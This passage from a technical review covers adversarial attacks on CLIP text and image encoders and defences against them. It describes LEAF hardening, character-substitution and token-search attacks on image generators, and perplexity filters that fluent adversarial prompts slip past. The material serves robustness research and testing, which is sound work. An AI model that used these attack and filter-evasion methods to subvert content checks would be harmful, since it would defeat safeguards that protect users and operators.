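$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LEAF}}(S)=\max_{S'\in\mathcal{N}_k(S)}\big\|E_T(S')-E_T^{0}(S)\big\|^2$$

where $\mathcal{N}_k(S)$ contains the permitted versions of the caption within a distance of $k$, and $k$ is 1 during training. Gradients can't change a character by a small amount, so LEAF looks for a damaging change in two steps:

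1. Pick 50 random positions in the caption, including the gaps between characters. Try a space in each one, and keep the position where it moves the embedding furthest.
2. Try 50 random characters in that position, and keep the one that moves the embedding furthest.

Training then adjusts the encoder to bring the embedding of the altered caption back to the original. The search may miss the worst possible change, but it took only 3.2 seconds for a batch of 128 captions, compared with 15 and 118 seconds for two versions of a more thorough attack called Charmer. On a small CLIP model, training with the faster search gave almost the same protection (59.8% accuracy under attack, compared with about 60.2%).

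The search also rejects any change that doesn't reduce the number of English words in the caption. Without such a rule, an attack can turn "a stop sign" into "a shop sign", which is a different request. The rule isn't perfect, because its word list lacks some rarer words, such as "smurf".

The rule also makes training work better. Without it, accuracy on altered news articles was 3 points higher, but accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures was 65.5% instead of 72.6%. Training an encoder to treat "bear" and "beer" alike makes it worse at telling real words apart. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that this kind of training had reduced the distances between the texts for ten ImageNet labels.

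### Results on classification and retrieval

The main tests used CLIP ViT-L/14, which has the same text encoder as Stable Diffusion 1.5. In one test, CLIP sorted news articles into four topics by comparing each article with one picture per topic, and the attack could change one character per article. In the other test, CLIP classified ImageNet pictures while an attack changed pixel values by up to 2.

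| Hardened encoders | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, attacked | News, unaltered | News, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 76.4% | 0.0% | 74.4% | 44.7% |
| Image only (FARE) | 74.7% | 47.6% | 78.7% | 44.5% |
| Text only (LEAF) | 73.4% | 0.0% | 73.9% | 60.1% |
| Both | 72.6% | 46.0% | 78.0% | 63.2% |

With the FARE image encoder in place, LEAF raised accuracy on attacked articles from 44.5% to 63.2%. An encoder trained on random single-character changes, under the same rule about English words, reached 54.4%, so more than half of the gain doesn't depend on searching for damaging changes. Hardening both encoders lowered accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures by 3.8 points.

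Most prompt searches compare text with text, and the hardened encoder is still weak at this. When short texts such as "World News", rather than pictures, represented the topics, hardening raised accuracy on attacked articles from 17.9% to 34.7%, compared with about 25% for guessing.

The retrieval test is more like a targeted prompt search. CLIP had to find the right photograph for each of 1,000 captions, while an attack changed characters to make the caption's embedding more similar to that of an unrelated sentence. With unaltered captions, standard CLIP ranked the right photograph first 49.1% of the time, and CLIP with both encoders hardened did so 48.7% of the time. After the attack changed two characters, the rate fell to 30.7% for standard CLIP and 40.2% for the hardened version. Hardening thus prevented a little more than half of the drop, while lowering the rate on unaltered captions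 by 0.4 percentage points.

### Results on generated pictures

Abad Rocamora and colleagues also put the hardened text encoders into Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL and ran their untargeted character search against each version. In the table, text similarity compares the altered caption with the original, and the picture score is 100 times the cosine between the picture and the original caption.

| Generator | Changed characters | Text similarity, standard | Text similarity, hardened | Picture score, standard | Picture score, hardened |
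|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 31.5 | 31.0 |
| | 1 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 27.5 | 28.0 |
| | 2 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 23.0 | 25.2 |
| | 4 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| SDXL | 0 | 1 | 1 | 31.9 | 31.8 |
| | 1 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 28.3 | 29.4 |
| | 2 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 24.7 | 27.1 |
| | 4 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 19.1 | 22.5 |

The hardened encoders did better whenever the attack changed any characters, but the pictures improved much less than text similarity did. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, with one changed character, hardening raised text similarity from 0.56 to 0.87 but the picture score by only half a point. With two changed characters, it prevented about 60% of the drop in text similarity but only about a third of the drop in the picture score.

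A likely reason is that LEAF trains only CLIP's summary vector to stay nearly the same when a word is misspelled, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates images from the token vectors. The misspelled word's token vector may still change a lot even if the summary vector barely changes. So a high text similarity on a hardened encoder doesn't show that the generator will ignore the misspelling.

The picture scores come from another CLIP model (ViT-B/16), so they are only a weak check. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also show SDXL's pictures for five captions with two changed characters each. Two of the five pictures had nothing to do with the caption when SDXL used the standard encoders, while all five resembled it with the hardened ones, though some had errors such as the wrong number of objects. This agrees with the scores, but five captions is a very small sample.

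### Rebuilding a caption from its embedding

Another of their experiments tests how much two texts with similar embeddings have in common. They embedded 100 captions and used PEZ to search for texts with the same embeddings, starting from random tokens. They then counted how many of the original words the search recovered, in any order.

| Model | Text encoder | Similarity reached | Words recovered |
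|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Standard | 0.89 | 34.4% |
| | Hardened | 0.95 | 46.4% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | Standard | 0.86 | 33.5% |
| | Hardened | 0.93 | 49.0% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-g/14 | Standard | 0.94 | 43.7% |
| | Hardened | 0.96 | 54.8% |

On standard CLIP, a text found by the search could have a similarity of 0.89 to the original caption while sharing only about a third of its words. That fraction somewhat overstates the loss of meaning, because it ignores synonyms and counts words like "a" and "the". But some of the missing words mattered. For a caption about an ugly hotel bathroom, the text found with the standard ViT-H/14 encoder left out "hotel", while the one found with the hardened encoder included "ugly", "hotel" and "bathroom". Word order was poor throughout, so even a similarity of 0.95 is weak evidence that two texts describe the same arrangement of objects.

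Perhaps surprisingly, the search did better on encoders trained to resist attacks. PEZ follows the gradient, which describes how the score changes only near the current prompt. If small changes to the text affect these encoders' embeddings less erratically, the gradient should remain a good guide over a longer distance, with fewer isolated peaks where the search can get stuck. Abad Rocamora and colleagues point to a similar effect in image models, where such training makes gradients easier to interpret.

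A tester might therefore get more meaningful prompts by searching with a hardened encoder, though those prompts may also contain more of the target's own words.

### Does a hardened encoder's score mean more?

Yang and Zhou (2026) provide fairly direct evidence for pictures in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*. They altered photographs to raise their similarity to the name of some other object, then checked whether an unrelated model detected that object. That model was ResNet-50, a classifier trained on labelled pictures without captions.

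They measured how much the alteration raised the classifier's score for the target label relative to its other labels. Some alterations raise the scores of many labels at once, so they subtracted the average rise for 16 randomly chosen other labels:

$$\text{evidence}=\Delta m_{\text{target}}-\frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{16}\Delta m_j$$

$\Delta m$ is the change in a label's relative score. For comparison, blending photographs half and half with real pictures of the target produced evidence of about 5.4. The table shows the results for the largest alterations, which could change a pixel value by up to 64 out of 255. PMG and TRADES are two other ways of hardening CLIP.

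| Encoder attacked | Similarity to target after the attack | Evidence from ResNet-50 | Target among ResNet-50's top five labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 0.49 | 0.66 | 2.0% |
| SigLIP | 0.28 | 0.35 | 1.3% |
| FARE | 0.38 | 3.29 | 18.0% |
| TeCoA | 0.32 | 4.98 | 26.7% |
| PMG | 0.32 | 4.90 | 26.3% |
| TRADES | 0.32 | 4.30 | 21.3% |

Images made against standard CLIP had the highest similarities, but ResNet-50 detected almost nothing of the target in them. Images made against the hardened encoders had lower similarities, and ResNet-50 detected much more of the target. Images made against SigLIP were low on both measures, so a low similarity isn't a good sign in itself. Comparing scores from different encoders isn't useful.

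Scores from the same encoder are also informative only if that encoder is hardened. On the four hardened encoders, pictures that gained more similarity also tended to show more evidence of the target. Yang and Zhou report rank correlations of 0.24 to 0.51 for FARE and TeCoA, compared with about zero for standard CLIP. When they ran a stronger attack on standard CLIP, similarity rose from 0.49 to 0.63 while the evidence fell from 0.75 to 0.61.

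The best of these results fell just short of the half-and-half blend's 5.4. When Yang and Zhou repeated the blending with other pictures, it gave 4.65, which TeCoA and PMG would have passed. Yang and Zhou therefore consider it undecided whether these attacks really produce the target.

The experiment altered pixels directly, which a prompt search can't do, so standard CLIP may mislead a prompt search less badly. The encoders also differ in ways other than hardening. Still, the results are a good reason to score pictures with a hardened encoder as well as the standard one.

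### What the hardening studies leave open

Abad Rocamora and colleagues didn't test LEAF against attacks that replace whole tokens, such as PEZ, GCG and random replacement, so their results don't show that it would stop them. The reconstruction test suggests that a token search can do well on a hardened encoder, although in that test a perfect answer (the original caption) always existed.

They trained the two encoders separately and didn't test attacks that change the text and the picture together. Someone who can alter both might find combinations that neither encoder resists.

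Work in 2026 has mostly continued on the image side. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines FARE with TeCoA, and *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) proposes another way to fine-tune the image encoder. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) also hardens the image encoder, and found that pictures altered to fool plain cosine similarity may stop working against a measure based on richer descriptions. This suggests that a tester could easily check a winning picture by scoring it against several detailed descriptions of the target as well as "a teapot".

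### Readability checks on prompts

Many searched prompts look like gibberish, so a simple defence is to reject prompts that don't read like language. The usual measure is perplexity, which a language model computes from the probability it gives each token:

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. Strings of fragments have far higher values.

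A long prompt can hide a short odd string from a perplexity check. Suppose 40 ordinary tokens have an average negative log-probability of 4, and the 8 tokens in the odd string average 10. The whole prompt averages 5, a perplexity of about 150, while the odd string alone has a perplexity of about 22,000. To catch such strings, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version of the check that averages over a short moving window. It also warns that the check works only against prompts people can't read, and that no single threshold suits every topic, because code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity.

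Evaluations from 2026 confirm the first of these limits for language models. *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (2026) set a filter to flag 1% of 735 real user prompts. The filter caught every randomly built adversarial prompt but missed a third of the more natural ones. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a perplexity check did not flag any fluent adversarial text at any of five thresholds.

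False alarms are a bigger problem for image generators, because ordinary image prompts are often barely grammatical. *On Discrete Prompt Optimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) describes DiffusionDB, a collection of two million prompts, as full of incomplete phrases, emojis and random characters. *When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability* (2025) tested two thresholds from earlier work on image prompts. The check flagged harmless prompts about as often as adversarial ones, or more often, at the lower threshold, and missed more than 80% of the adversarial prompts at the higher one.

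A perplexity threshold for image prompts has to be set using real image prompts, and a report should give the false alarms alongside the detections. It should also say which search produced the adversarial prompts, because a filter that blocks all of GCG's prompts may let through most of those from a search that uses a language model. Low perplexity doesn't show that a prompt kept its original meaning, because a prompt that lost it, such as "a shop sign", can still be perfectly readable.

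Spelling correction looks like a natural defence against changed characters, but Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite earlier work that broke such correctors easily.

### Choosing judges that fail differently

Judges with the same image encoder are especially likely to be misled by the same images. Schlarmann and colleagues altered photographs to mislead OpenFlamingo, a vision-language model, then tested LLaVA on them. LLaVA has a different language model but the same CLIP image encoder. Its captioning score was 115.5 on ordinary photographs and 25.5 on the altered ones. With a FARE encoder instead, LLaVA scored 109 to 116 on the same altered photographs.

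*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern among hardened encoders. Altered pictures transferred well between CLIP-based encoders and between two encoders from another family, AdvXL, but poorly from one family to the other, even though all the systems used the same language model. The encoder therefore matters more than the language model when choosing a second judge.

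Hardening can also give models more weaknesses in common. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) altered pictures to fool one model, with pixel changes of up to 4, and tried them on others. Among four hardened classifiers, a simple attack fooled the model it was made for only about 30% of the time and the other models 5.8% of the time on average. Among four standard classifiers, it fooled its own model every time and the others 2.8% of the time. Relative to its success on the model it was made for, the attack carried over to other models far more often among the hardened classifiers, but 5.8% is still low.

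The effect was much stronger for defences that clean a picture before it reaches a classifier, for example by blurring, compressing or partly regenerating it. Pictures made against one such defence got past eight others 80.4% of the time on average. Wang and colleagues conclude that designers should treat diversity as a security goal in its own right. Testing with both the FARE and TeCoA versions of CLIP is therefore a weaker check than testing with one of them and a classifier trained without captions.

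A check on the finished picture also works however the search found the prompt. It can catch a fluent prompt, a misspelling or an unlucky starting noise, as long as the judge recognises the target. But if the generator encodes prompts with CLIP's text encoder, a CLIP judge of the same size uses that encoder to embed the target text, while an object detector or a classifier like ResNet-50 doesn't use it.

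Before relying on such a judge, a tester can adapt three of Yang and Zhou's controls:

1. Show the judge real and generated pictures of teapots, to make sure that it recognises them.
2. Blend pictures from the original prompt with pictures of teapots in increasing proportions. The judge's score for "teapot" should rise steadily.
3. For pictures from the adversarial prompt, also record the scores for unrelated objects. If "lamp" and "dog" rise as much as "teapot", the picture has confused the judge without showing it a teapot.

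A classifier can only identify things it has labels for. Yang and Zhou left out textures and finer categories for this reason, and a tester targeting a painter's style would have the same problem. For such targets, a person will usually have to be the independent judge.
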